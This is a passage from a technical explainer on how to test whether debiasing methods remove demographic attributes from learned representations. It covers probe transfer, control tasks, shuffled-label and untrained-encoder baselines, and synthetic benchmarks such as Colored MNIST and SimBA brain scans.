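- An *accidental* correlation has nothing to do with the attribute and exists only because the sample is finite. If several women in a small sample happen to support the same football club, the club's name will predict gender in that sample and nowhere else.

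"Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited" concludes that the 2018 probes had found correlations limited to one collection of tweets, which would not bias the model's decisions on new data. In the same study, 28 people tried to guess the writers' gender from the tweets that the probes had labelled most confidently, but couldn't do so reliably. Their failure is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a classifier can use patterns that people don't notice.

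### What a failed transfer leaves open

The results fit sample-specific correlations better than accidental ones, although Barrett and colleagues mention both as explanations. The probe scored 67.9% for age on authors who were not in its training data. An accidental correlation among the training authors should not help with new ones, so some correlation with age must have held across the whole collection. Anyone with vectors and some age labels from that collection could have used it to predict age.

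It is harder to tell whether the small scores are real. On 49,600 tweets by 100 authors, the usual standard error is 0.22 points, which would put 52.6% more than 11 standard errors above chance. But a probe that is right about one tweet by an author is more likely to be right about the next. With $m$ tweets per author and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the standard error becomes

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)}$$

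With 496 tweets per author, a within-author correlation of only 0.05 raises the standard error to 1.1 points, which puts 52.6% about 2.3 standard errors above chance. The original collection has the same problem. It has 436 authors, so if each wrote about the same number of tweets, the 10,000 test tweets come from about 26 people. With the same correlation, the standard error is about 2.2 points. The 17.9 points of leakage for age are far too large to be noise, but the 3.7 points for gender after debiasing might be noise.

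The experiment also covers less than its conclusion suggests. Neither of the new Twitter collections had age labels, so only the gender probes were tested on new tweets, while the age probes were always tested on a new domain. The study did not include race, which had leaked most in the original mention-detection experiment.

A more basic problem is that the probes were fixed. Suppose one coordinate of a vector records whether a review contains "bling". In accessory reviews, the word predicts the younger of two age groups with 70% accuracy, and in film reviews it predicts the older group with the same accuracy. A probe trained on accessory reviews will score 70% on them, 30% on film reviews, and 50% on an equal mixture. If the probe is retrained on film reviews, it will score 70% on those. The fixed probe's 50% on the mixture therefore doesn't mean the vectors contain no information about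 age.

There is good evidence that a probe for language models can fail on a new dataset even when the information it looks for is present. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes to predict from a model's internal vectors whether its answer to a question was correct. They used seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Probes trained on one dataset mostly did much worse on the others, except between similar tasks such as two sets of general-knowledge questions. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh didn't solve the problem. But a probe trained on the target dataset worked well, so the information was present in a different direction. The probes' weight vectors mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The study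 tested for correct answers, not demographic attributes, but it shows that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove the information is absent.

A fixed probe can fail even when its direction is still right, because its decision threshold is wrong. Suppose its scores for two age groups follow normal distributions with means of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ and a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold at zero, the probe is 69% accurate. If every score on a new dataset is 3 higher, the probe assigns nearly everybody to the first group and its accuracy drops to 50.3%. Its AUC is 0.76 on both datasets, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change their order. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a study of probes that flag harmful requests, found that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. We can't tell from the accuracies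 in the Twitter comparison whether the probe failed in this way or information was really lost, so AUCs would help.

The new texts may also simply say less about their authors. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows how to allow for this by comparing a probe's score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score possible from a chosen part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score possible from all of it. The share of the range between them that the probe recovers is

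$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg tested this on small networks that estimate an overall effect from several simulated studies. When the data changed, a probe's $R^2$ (the share of variation it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe therefore recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so its lower $R^2$ was not evidence of a worse representation. For the blogs and reviews, a classifier trained directly on the text would estimate the ceiling.

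### New examples, new people and new domains

"Held out" can mean several things, and the right choice depends on the purpose of the test.

The weakest form of held-out testing only requires new examples. If the same people appear in the training and test data, a probe can learn to associate a person's favourite topic with that person's gender. It will then score well without having learned anything that applies to strangers. Testing on new people prevents this, and testing on a new domain also stops patterns specific to one collection from raising the score.

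A probe's result also depends on whether the debiasing method was fitted on the data being probed, since a guarantee like LEACE's is exact only on the examples used to fit the eraser. He et al. therefore used three separate groups of people, fitting the eraser on the first, training the attackers on the second and testing them on the third. This left the attackers with only a fifth of the people available for training.

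| Test | What a high score means | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| New examples, same people | The probe can label more texts by people it knows | Identifying the group of a known author's unlabelled texts |
| New people, same collection | Someone with a few labels can infer the rest | Privacy |
| New domain, fixed probe | The same pattern predicts the attribute elsewhere | Robustness |
| New domain, retrained probe | The new vectors contain the attribute | Privacy, and a warning about fairness |
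| Data the debiasing method never used | The attribute remains in vectors the method was not fitted to | All three goals |

An attacker such as the hospital that knows its own patients' treatment history can train a probe on the collection it wants to attack, so for privacy it doesn't matter whether the probe also works on another. The 67.9% for age would be a real privacy leak for the people in PAN16, the original collection, even if nobody could reuse the probe on blogs.

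Fairness depends on how a model's decisions affect the people it will serve, and Barrett and colleagues are right that a correlation found only in the training collection need not affect those people. But even if a fixed probe fails on a new population, the decisions can still be unfair, because the model's final layer may use a different pattern from the probe. Measuring the gap in decisions or error rates between groups in that population is a more direct test.

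Robustness is different again, because the main danger is correlations that are specific to one sample. A model that relies on the word "bling" to make its predictions will do worse when the word's meaning changes. A probe that works on one collection and fails on the next may therefore have found a cue that a robust model should ignore. The probe can't show whether the model uses that cue, but the model's task accuracy on the new collection can help to determine this.

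### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They worked on part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe has to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

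$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

The vectors came from ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the gap between the two, was 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it was far better at memorising the random tags. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help.

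To apply this idea to the tweets, a researcher could give every author a random label, train a probe on some of each author's tweets and test it on the rest. If the probe recognises the author of 20% of the test tweets and guesses on the others, it will get about 60% of the random labels right. If it also scores 60% on real gender, its selectivity is zero, and recognising authors is enough to explain all 10 points of apparent leakage.

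Even a linear probe has enough capacity to memorise individual authors. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that if each of 436 authors had a single typical vector of 300 numbers, with the vectors in no special arrangement, a linear rule could reproduce almost any random division of the authors into two groups. Real tweets vary around such typical vectors, so accuracy would be lower, but using a simple probe does not rule out memorisation.

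The random labels have to vary with any other feature the probe could use to predict the real labels. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) distinguish successful from failed internal states of language models. Some positions in the model's reasoning have higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 in AUC on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model, so they had detected more than position.

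*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as the baseline for judging probes, but these tasks have critics. Pimentel and colleagues object that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, which makes it a rather different problem from the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the vectors come from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the representation and the probe's capacity, so selectivity isn't a pure measure of either.

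Leakage can also be high when selectivity is low, because a network that is good at memorising can still predict gender correctly for people outside its training data. In a privacy test on new people, subtracting the control score from the probe's score would hide leaks that an attacker could exploit.

### Shuffled labels and untrained encoders

A simpler control is to shuffle the training labels and retrain the probe. Because each person gets a random label, held-out accuracy should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the experiment has a flaw, such as examples that appear, with their labels, in both the training and held-out sets.

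Barrett and colleagues tested four probes on shuffled gender and age labels, and all four scored within half a point of 50%. They take this as a sign that their models were not overly expressive, but they shuffled only the test labels. Any fixed probe will score about 50% on labels unrelated to the texts, however good it is at memorising. To test for memorisation, they would have had to train the probes on random labels. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) makes the same distinction in a study of video models. One of its controls gives a probe the same vector for every example, which guarantees an AUC of exactly 0.500, and the paper warns against offering such a result as evidence on its own.

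Retraining on shuffled labels is especially useful when a researcher chooses the best of many probes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used probes to predict whether four language models had answered medical questions correctly. With shuffled training labels, the average AUC across all layers was 0.488, but the best layer reached 0.622 for one model and style of question. With real labels, the scores were 0.710 to 0.770, so the probes had detected a real signal, but an AUC of 0.6 from the best layer could easily have been luck. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing the layer using only the training data and averaging its shuffled-label scores over five random seeds.

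Researchers often probe every layer of a model for protected attributes. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), for example, reports that probes could predict the demographics of people talking to Gemma and Llama models better than simple baselines in some of the later layers. Some layers would beat a baseline by chance, so the best ones should also have to beat the best layers from shuffled data.

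Another control replaces the trained encoder with an untrained one with random weights. If a probe does equally well on both, training may have added nothing that the probe can detect. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's basic word vectors through an untrained network. A linear probe on the result predicted part of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. However, selectivity was lower for the untrained network, at 20.6 points compared with 31.4, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising individual words.

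*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The test trains the same probe on $B$ randomly reinitialised copies of a model and counts how many do at least as well as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that do at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

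The experiment used 100 random copies of BERT and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes for positive or negative sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the real BERT, but they did not do significantly better there than on the random copies at any layer.

BERT's vectors can still contain information about sentiment, because a word like "terrible" reveals it and even an untrained network passes much of that information through. The same is true of gender when a biography contains the word "husband". Comparison with an untrained encoder therefore shows what training added, but it doesn't measure privacy. If debiasing lowers a gender probe's performance to the level it reaches on an untrained encoder, the vectors may still reveal a great deal about gender.

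### What the text already gives away

For large language models, the most important baseline is often one computed from the input text alone. Garg re-examined four influential studies, which had claimed that language models represent geography, the state of a board game, truth and the demographics of their users. Some of the claims held up against this baseline, but the text largely explained others. So a high score from a probe for users' gender is not enough to show that a model represents their gender, because simple features of their words might predict it just as well.

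A probe may also detect where a text came from. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes to identify three types of reasoning from the internal vectors of Qwen3-14B. The probes were 100% accurate, but each type of reasoning came from a different benchmark. The researchers then used linear regression to remove the part of the vectors that could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

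The conclusion that format explained the whole result goes too far, because the benchmark and the type of reasoning coincided exactly. Linearly removing one also removes the other, whatever the probe had detected. Separating the two explanations requires data in which the same type of reasoning appears in several formats. Likewise, if all the women's biographies in a collection came from one website and all the men's from another, no later adjustment could show whether a probe had detected gender or the website.

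Some probes pass a stricter test, in which the text's wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a language model needs to answer a query. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79.1% accurate on the feature that the wording disguised, while two of the stronger text-based classifiers reached about 62%. A debiasing study could run a similar test on biographies whose wording suggests the wrong gender.

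In a privacy test, how much the text baseline matters depends on whether the recipient has the original conversation. A recipient who has it can already predict the user's gender from the words, so the vectors add little. If the recipient gets only the vectors, everything the probe recovers from them is leakage, even if a simple word count on the conversation would have recovered it too.

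## How does a synthetic dataset with a known rule test a debiasing method?

In a synthetic dataset, the researcher decides how often an unwanted cue points to the right answer, and so can separate properties that always occur together in a real dataset.

### Coloured digits

The standard example is Colored MNIST, which researchers make from MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The design has five steps:

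1. Choose the true rule. Here the shape of the digit determines the right answer.
2. Add a cue. Each of the ten digits gets a colour of its own, such as red for 0 and green for 1.
3. Set the strength of the bias. In the version that *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) uses, the background of a training image has its digit's colour with probability $p$, and otherwise one of the other nine colours at random.
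4. Train the model on the biased images.
5. Test it on images where the colour is uninformative or misleading.

Researchers call a training image bias-aligned if its colour matches its digit and bias-conflicting if it doesn't. With 60,000 training images and $p = 0.95$, about 57,000 are aligned and 3,000 are conflicting.

Suppose one model looks only at the colour, while another looks only at the shape and is right 98% of the time. Their scores depend on the test images as follows:

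| Test images | Colour matches digit | Model that reads colour | Model that reads shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bias as in training | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| No bias | 10% | 10% | 98% |
| Colours always misleading | 0% | 0% | 98% |

A test set drawn in the same way as the training data would make the two models look almost equally good. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) therefore tests on an unbiased set and on one that assigns the colours to different digits.

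*Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* applies this design to photographs of dogs, with geometric shapes in the background that indicate the breed. A standard classifier had an average F1 score of 0.926 with the shapes and 0.419 without them. ISNet, a network designed to ignore backgrounds, scored 0.548 with the shapes, 0.553 without them and 0.548 when they indicated the wrong breed. Testing only on photographs with the correct shapes would have made ISNet look far worse than the standard classifier, even though it performed better without them.

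These scores show whether a model relies on the cue. To find out whether its representation still contains the cue, a researcher has to train a held-out probe to predict the colour. The probe's images should be unbiased, like Elazar and Goldberg's balanced tweets, so that it can't guess the colour from the digit. A score reliably above 10% then means the representation contains colour.

The strength of a bias also depends on how visible the cue is. In *Information-Theoretic Bias Assessment Of Learned Representations Of Pretrained Face Recognition*, Li and Abd-Almageed (2021) give each digit a central colour and vary how widely the actual colours spread around it. A wide spread makes the colours of different digits overlap, which weakens the bias even though every digit keeps its central colour.

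### What the researcher gains

A synthetic dataset can contain as many examples of a rare combination as the test needs. Debiasing studies that use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, usually test whether a model can tell blond hair from other hair, and hair color correlates with gender in these photographs. According to *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, the test set has 9,767 photographs of women who are not blond but only 180 of blond men. If a model classifies 80% of those men correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is 3 percentage points, so a small improvement is hard to detect.

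The researcher can also change the cue and nothing else. Recolouring a 3 from blue to red gives an exact counterfactual, the image as it would have been in the other colour. Swapping "he" for "she" in a biography only approximates one.

With a synthetic dataset, the researcher can often find out how well a perfect debiasing method would do, for example by training the same model on data without the bias.

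### Three hidden numbers

The simulation by Simai and colleagues uses these advantages to test erasure itself. Each example starts with three independent hidden numbers, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, from a standard normal distribution. The attribute depends on the first of them through a score

$$s = \alpha\, u_1 + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, also standard normal. Sorting the examples by $s$ and cutting them into four equal groups gives the attribute, $c$. If $\alpha = 0$, the attribute has nothing to do with $u_1$, and if $\alpha = 1$, it is simply the quarter that $u_1$ falls into. The square root keeps the variance of $s$ at 1, so changing $\alpha$ changes only the strength of the connection.

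A fixed map then turns the hidden numbers and the attribute into a vector of 16 numbers. The vector contains the three hidden numbers, a four-number code for the attribute value, and nine numbers that a random neural network computes from those seven. Each combination of hidden numbers and attribute gives a different vector, so this step loses no information.

Simai and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 6,000 such vectors at each of nine values of $\alpha$ and tested it on 2,000 more. A classifier could identify the attribute from the original vectors every time. After erasure, a neural probe's accuracy stayed near 25% at every value of $\alpha$, which is chance for four equally common values. Even with a known rule, a test on 2,000 vectors could have missed a leak of one or two percentage points, and another kind of probe might have found more.

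The synthetic dataset shows what the method removed along with the attribute. An ideal method would preserve $u_2$ and $u_3$, but it must remove some of $u_1$ when $\alpha$ is above zero. For networks trained to recover the hidden numbers from the erased vectors, $R^2$ stayed nearly perfect for $u_2$ and $u_3$ and fell gradually for $u_1$ as $\alpha$ increased. A method that destroyed all three numbers would have had the same probe accuracy of 25%.

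One can even work out how much of $u_1$ it is possible to keep. Replace $u_1$ with its rank among examples that have the same attribute value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranks have the same distribution in every group, so they reveal nothing about the attribute. Let $Q_c(V)$ be the value of $u_1$ at rank $V$ in group $c$. The best guess of $u_1$ from the rank alone is the average over the four groups, which gives

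$$R^2_{\max} = \mathrm{Var}\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{c} Q_c(V)\Big)$$

No representation that is independent of the attribute can do better, because matching the ranks makes the four values rise and fall together as closely as possible. The limit on $R^2$ for $u_1$ is 1 at $\alpha = 0$, about 0.78 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and about 0.11 at $\alpha = 1$. A method that scored far below these limits would be removing more than it had to. The limit at $\alpha = 0.5$ is consistent with Simai and colleagues' finding that their method kept most of $u_1$ up to that point.

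Their decoder can also convert a vector to another attribute value, and here the fixed map supplies the exact right answer. They computed the vector that the same hidden numbers would have produced with the new attribute, and compared it with the decoder's output:

| $\alpha$ | Error of converted vector | Error if left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 1.530 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 1.533 |
| 0.75 | 0.118 | 1.537 |
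| 1 | 0.206 | 1.544 |

A classifier trained on the original vectors assigned every converted vector to the intended attribute value at every $\alpha$. On real data, that perfect score might have been the only evidence available, and researchers would not have known that the error had grown almost 19-fold.

Much of the growth was unavoidable, though. At $\alpha = 1$, an example whose $u_1$ is in the lowest quarter always has the lowest attribute value. Changing the attribute while keeping $u_1$ gives a combination that never occurs in the data. A decoder that has learned the data perfectly will instead move $u_1$ into the range for the new value. If the new value is chosen at random from the other three, the mean squared error in $u_1$ is then at least about 2.4. The published errors seem to be averages over the 16 coordinates, so $u_1$ alone contributes about 0.15 of the 0.206.

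The simulation is also easier than real erasure. The hidden numbers appear unaltered in the vector, so at $\alpha = 0$ a perfect eraser could keep those three coordinates and delete the other thirteen. Simai and colleagues tested only their own method on it. Failing would have been strong evidence against the method, but passing is weaker evidence that it works.

### Photographs, faces and brain scans

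Other datasets add a cue to more realistic images. Corrupted CIFAR-10 uses small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and frogs. The model must identify the object, and the cue is a type of image damage, such as fog or pixelation, that usually appears with one kind of object. Unlike a coloured background, heavy damage can hide the object, so the best achievable accuracy depends on the type of damage as well as the method.

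For faces, Li and Abd-Almageed used StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic portraits. They combined the hair style and face shape of one generated face with the colouring of another. They also chose the proportions of men and women and of four skin tones, which they used as a stand-in for race. They expressed these proportions as an entropy. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.693 for equal numbers of men and women and 0.325 for nine women to one man.

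One study tested a measure of bias rather than a debiasing method. The measure is the mutual information between the representation and the attribute, estimated by a neural network and divided by the entropy of the attribute. A useful measure should fall when the researcher weakens the bias. This one fell as the proportions of the training faces became more equal, and as the colours in the study's version of Colored MNIST spread out. Distance correlation, another measure of dependence, did not keep falling at the wider colour spreads.

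Generated faces give less control than coloured digits, because the researchers knew the proportions exactly but not everything that varied with them. The generator was trained on real photographs, so it may have picked up connections the researchers never chose, such as one between sex and hair length. The researchers also chose the four generated faces that supplied the colouring by hand.

Medical simulations give more control over what differs between groups. SimBA (Simulated Bias in Artificial Medical Images) makes brain scans by deforming a template of an average brain. A smooth deformation of the whole brain creates an individual, a local deformation in one region represents a disease, and one in another region marks membership of the bias group. The shapes of these deformations come from 50 real scans.

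Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, simulated 2,002 people this way. The bias deformation affected 70% of those with the disease and 30% of those without it. They made three versions of every person's scan: one without the bias deformation, one with it next to the diseased region, and one with it in the opposite half of the brain. They then trained the same network on each version, with the same starting weights and training-test split, so that only the deformation differed.

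The nearby bias raised accuracy from 84.8% to 87.7%, because the test scans had the same bias and the network could use it as a shortcut. It also opened a large gap between the groups in the true positive rate. The researchers compared three remedies. Reweighing gives each combination of disease and group the weight

$$\frac{P(\text{disease status})\,P(\text{group})}{P(\text{disease status, group})}$$

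so that a diseased person inside the bias group counts about 0.71 times and one outside it about 1.67 times. Unlearning trains the encoder until a classifier can no longer predict the bias group from its output. The last remedy was a separate model for each group.

| Method | Gap due to nearby bias | Gap due to distant bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 points | 17.4 points |
| Reweighing | 0.4 | −0.8 |
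| Unlearning | 12.2 | 4.6 |
| Separate models | −2.3 | −3.1 |

Each figure is the gap in the true positive rate minus the gap that the same method produced on the scans without bias. This subtraction makes the separate models look better than they were, because they had a gap of 22.9 points even on the unbiased scans. That gap arose because each model was trained on very different numbers of people with and without the disease. Without the unbiased scans, a researcher could easily have attributed it to the deformation.

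In the nearby-bias case, reweighing lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 84.3%. The unbiased version of the dataset showed that this network could reach at most 84.8% without the shortcut, so reweighing fell only 0.5 percentage points short of that limit. On real scans, with no unbiased version for comparison, the whole drop would look like accuracy lost to making the model fairer.

Unlearning reduced the bias classifier to chance but left a gap of 12.2 points. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the two deformations may have been too similar for the network to separate. The classifier's score is also suspect, because the network's disease predictions contain information about the group. The published rates imply that guessing "bias group" whenever the unlearned network predicts disease would be right about 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. Much of this comes from the planted correlation between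 disease and group. But among people with the same disease status, the guess would still be right 56% to 57% of the time if the groups were equally large. The representation must therefore contain at least this much information about the group. The bias classifier took part in the training and, like other training-time adversaries, had stopped detecting group information that remained in the representation.

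Unlearning also reduced accuracy on the scans without bias, from 84.8% to 79.3%, and made the results vary widely between runs. A test of a debiasing method should therefore include unbiased data, because someone who applies the method to real data may be mistaken about what the bias is.

### Methods that look for the exceptions

The conflicting examples are the only training data on which the true rule and the cue give different answers. If the dataset comes with bias labels, a method can find these examples directly and give them more weight. Many methods are meant to work without such labels. As Hong, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks*, some of them assume that the cue is easier to learn than the true rule. They train an auxiliary model that is meant to rely on the cue, and treat the examples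 it gets wrong as conflicting. A common choice for the weight of an example is

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{aux}}}{L_{\text{aux}} + L_{\text{main}}}$$

where $L_{\text{aux}}$ and $L_{\text{main}}$ are the losses of the auxiliary model and the main one. A red 1 might have losses of 4 and 1, which gives it a weight of 0.8. A green 1 with losses of 0.1 and 0.4 gets 0.2.

Learning from Failure (LfF), a method from 2020, trains the auxiliary model with the loss $(1-q^\gamma)/\gamma$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $q^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.7$, an example has a weight of 0.93 if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, and 0.20 if it gives it 10%. The model therefore learns mostly from the examples it finds easy, and it relies more and more on the easy cue.

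Colored MNIST suits this approach because colour is much easier to learn than shape. If shape, the true rule, were easier to learn, the auxiliary model would learn it instead, and the weights would push the main model towards colour. Success on coloured digits can't show whether the misleading cue is also easier to learn than the true rule in other datasets.

Reweighting can't help when there are no conflicting examples ($p = 1$), because "red means 0" and "round means 0" then fit the training data equally well. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) gets round this with two pretrained models. A vision-language model lists the visible features of each picture, and a statistical test picks the one most informative about the class. An image editor then changes that feature, for example by turning a young woman into a young man in a dataset where most of the young people are women. Seo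 and colleagues report strong results even when every training example is aligned. These results don't show what a method could learn from the biased data alone, because the pretrained models add information that the dataset lacks.

### Several cues at once

A dataset with only one planted cue can't show how removing that cue affects a model's reliance on other cues. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) introduced Multi-Color MNIST, in which the left and right halves of the background have different colours and each colour correlates with the digit. LfF's auxiliary model found only the left colour, the more salient cue. *Bias In, Bias Out?* notes that reducing a model's reliance on one attribute may increase its reliance on another.

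A debiasing method's accuracy can fall quickly as the bias in its training data gets stronger. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) proposes a method called GMBM and tests it on images of digits whose foreground and background colours are both correlated with the digit. GMBM was the most accurate of the methods compared at every bias strength, but its accuracy on unbiased test images fell from 96.1% when each colour matched the digit in 90% of training images to 91.5% at 95% and 74.6% at 99%. One reason may be that few training images have both colours mismatched with the digit. If the two colours vary independently, about 600 of the 60,000 training images do at 90%, 150 at 95% and only 6 at 99%.

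Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) increased the number of cues to seven in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*. Each image in their Biased MNIST dataset has a digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven cues correlate with the digit: its position and colour, the background colour, the texture and its colour, and the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells. Each cue takes the value usually paired with the digit 70% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing, which is the rate expected by chance.

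They compared eight training methods on this dataset, on hair colour in CelebA, and on GQA-OOD, a collection of questions about photographs that includes many rare answers. The figures are accuracies that give rare and common groups equal weight:

| Method | Uses bias labels | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Upweighting rare groups | Yes | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
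| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's loss) | Yes | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| RUBi (downweights what the cue alone can predict) | Yes | 87.2% | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| Learning Not to Learn (gradient reversal) | Yes | 79.2% | 40.6% | 28.6% |
| IRMv1 (seeks a rule that works in every group) | Yes | 79.8% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| LfF | No | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling (penalises large outputs) | No | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

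Group DRO was almost the best method on CelebA and the worst on Biased MNIST, and LfF was the reverse. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between the two datasets is about −0.5, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. Someone who chose a method by its results on one dataset would have done badly on the other.

Synthetic results may sometimes carry over to photographs. In the third column, the rank correlation between Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD is about 0.67, while that between CelebA and GQA-OOD is close to zero. On these figures, Biased MNIST, which uses synthetic digits with seven cues, would have been a better guide to GQA-OOD than CelebA would, even though CelebA and GQA-OOD both consist of photographs.

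However, that agreement is fragile. The GQA-OOD scores for methods with bias labels average over four ways of dividing the data, one of which has 133,328 groups. When the data is divided only into common and rare answers, Group DRO scores 46.9% and IRMv1 47.2%, and the correlation with Biased MNIST disappears. Eight methods are also too few for a reliable correlation, and the researchers ran each method only once on the photographs.

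The digits help explain why the methods with labels struggled. In the main comparison, these methods received labels for one cue at a time and generally remained vulnerable to the other six. Even with labels for all seven cues, every one of these methods still did worse than standard training. Seven cues with ten values each have ten million combinations, so nearly all the groups that a method such as Group DRO tries to balance are empty.

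A planted cue tests a method only if the model can use it. When Shrestha and colleagues first tested a digit's position in the grid as a cue, accuracy differed by only 2.2 to 8.7 points between digits in their usual position and digits elsewhere. The gaps rose to between 11.1 and 25.6 points when they added layers that give the network information about position in the image. A method could therefore look robust to position merely because the network could not detect it.

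### Tuning on the answer

Researchers can easily make unbiased validation data from a synthetic dataset and use it to choose a method's settings, but the method then benefits from knowledge that its users won't have. Shrestha and colleagues varied the validation data for CelebA from more biased than the training set to biased in the opposite direction. For upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi, accuracy on blond men depended heavily on which validation data they used. At its published setting of $\gamma = 0.7$, LfF reached 86% accuracy on blond men but did poorly on everyone else. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.1 gave the best overall result.

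*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) avoids this advantage in part of its evaluation. Its experiments with simple artificial cues used balanced validation data, but its SimBA training, validation and test scans all had the same bias, with the deformation agreeing with the disease label 65% of the time. The paper notes that balanced validation data often can't be obtained in medical practice. But a model can score well on biased test data by using the shortcut, so the most informative arrangement is to choose the settings on biased data and score the final model on unbiased data.

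### Are real biases like planted ones?

The usual benchmarks use very strong biases. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), a software package for comparing debiasing methods, lists match rates of 99% to 99.9% for digits with one biased colour and 90% to 99% for digits with two. Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has a match rate of 95%.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Debiasing* that real biases differ in kind as well as in strength. In Colored MNIST, every image has a colour, and every colour is associated with a digit. In COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, skateboards appear mostly with men, but most photographs contain no skateboard. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show men and half show women, and 5% show a skateboard, always with a man. A skateboard then identifies a man with certainty, but 52.6% of the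 remaining photographs show women, so the absence of a skateboard barely helps predict gender.

They measure the bias of a cue value $a$ by how much it changes the distribution of the right answer $y$:

$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y)\,\Vert\,P(y \mid a)\big)$$

They then calculate the bias prevalence, which is the share of examples that contain a cue value with a bias above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence is 1 in the usual benchmarks, 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for criminal offenders. Most examples in the real datasets are neither aligned nor conflicting, because they contain no strongly biased value.

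Methods that work without bias labels failed when Kuang and colleagues tested them on data with low prevalence. They probably failed because they need an auxiliary model that learns only the cue. If most examples have no useful cue, the auxiliary model has to learn the true rule to do well on them, and its mistakes no longer identify the conflicting examples. Kuang and colleagues propose a change to these methods that improved results at both high and low prevalence.

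A researcher can plant rare cues in synthetic data as easily as common ones. Kuang and colleagues added one setting with strong but rare cues and another with weak and rare cues. *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026) similarly compares a weak and a strong version of the same SimBA deformation. But realism is harder to add when nobody knows what the real bias looks like. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, notes that SimBA needs an expert to choose the brain regions and that its groups are hypothetical. Stanley and colleagues say their results are unlikely to apply directly to models for real scans, which contain many interacting biases that people may not be able to see.

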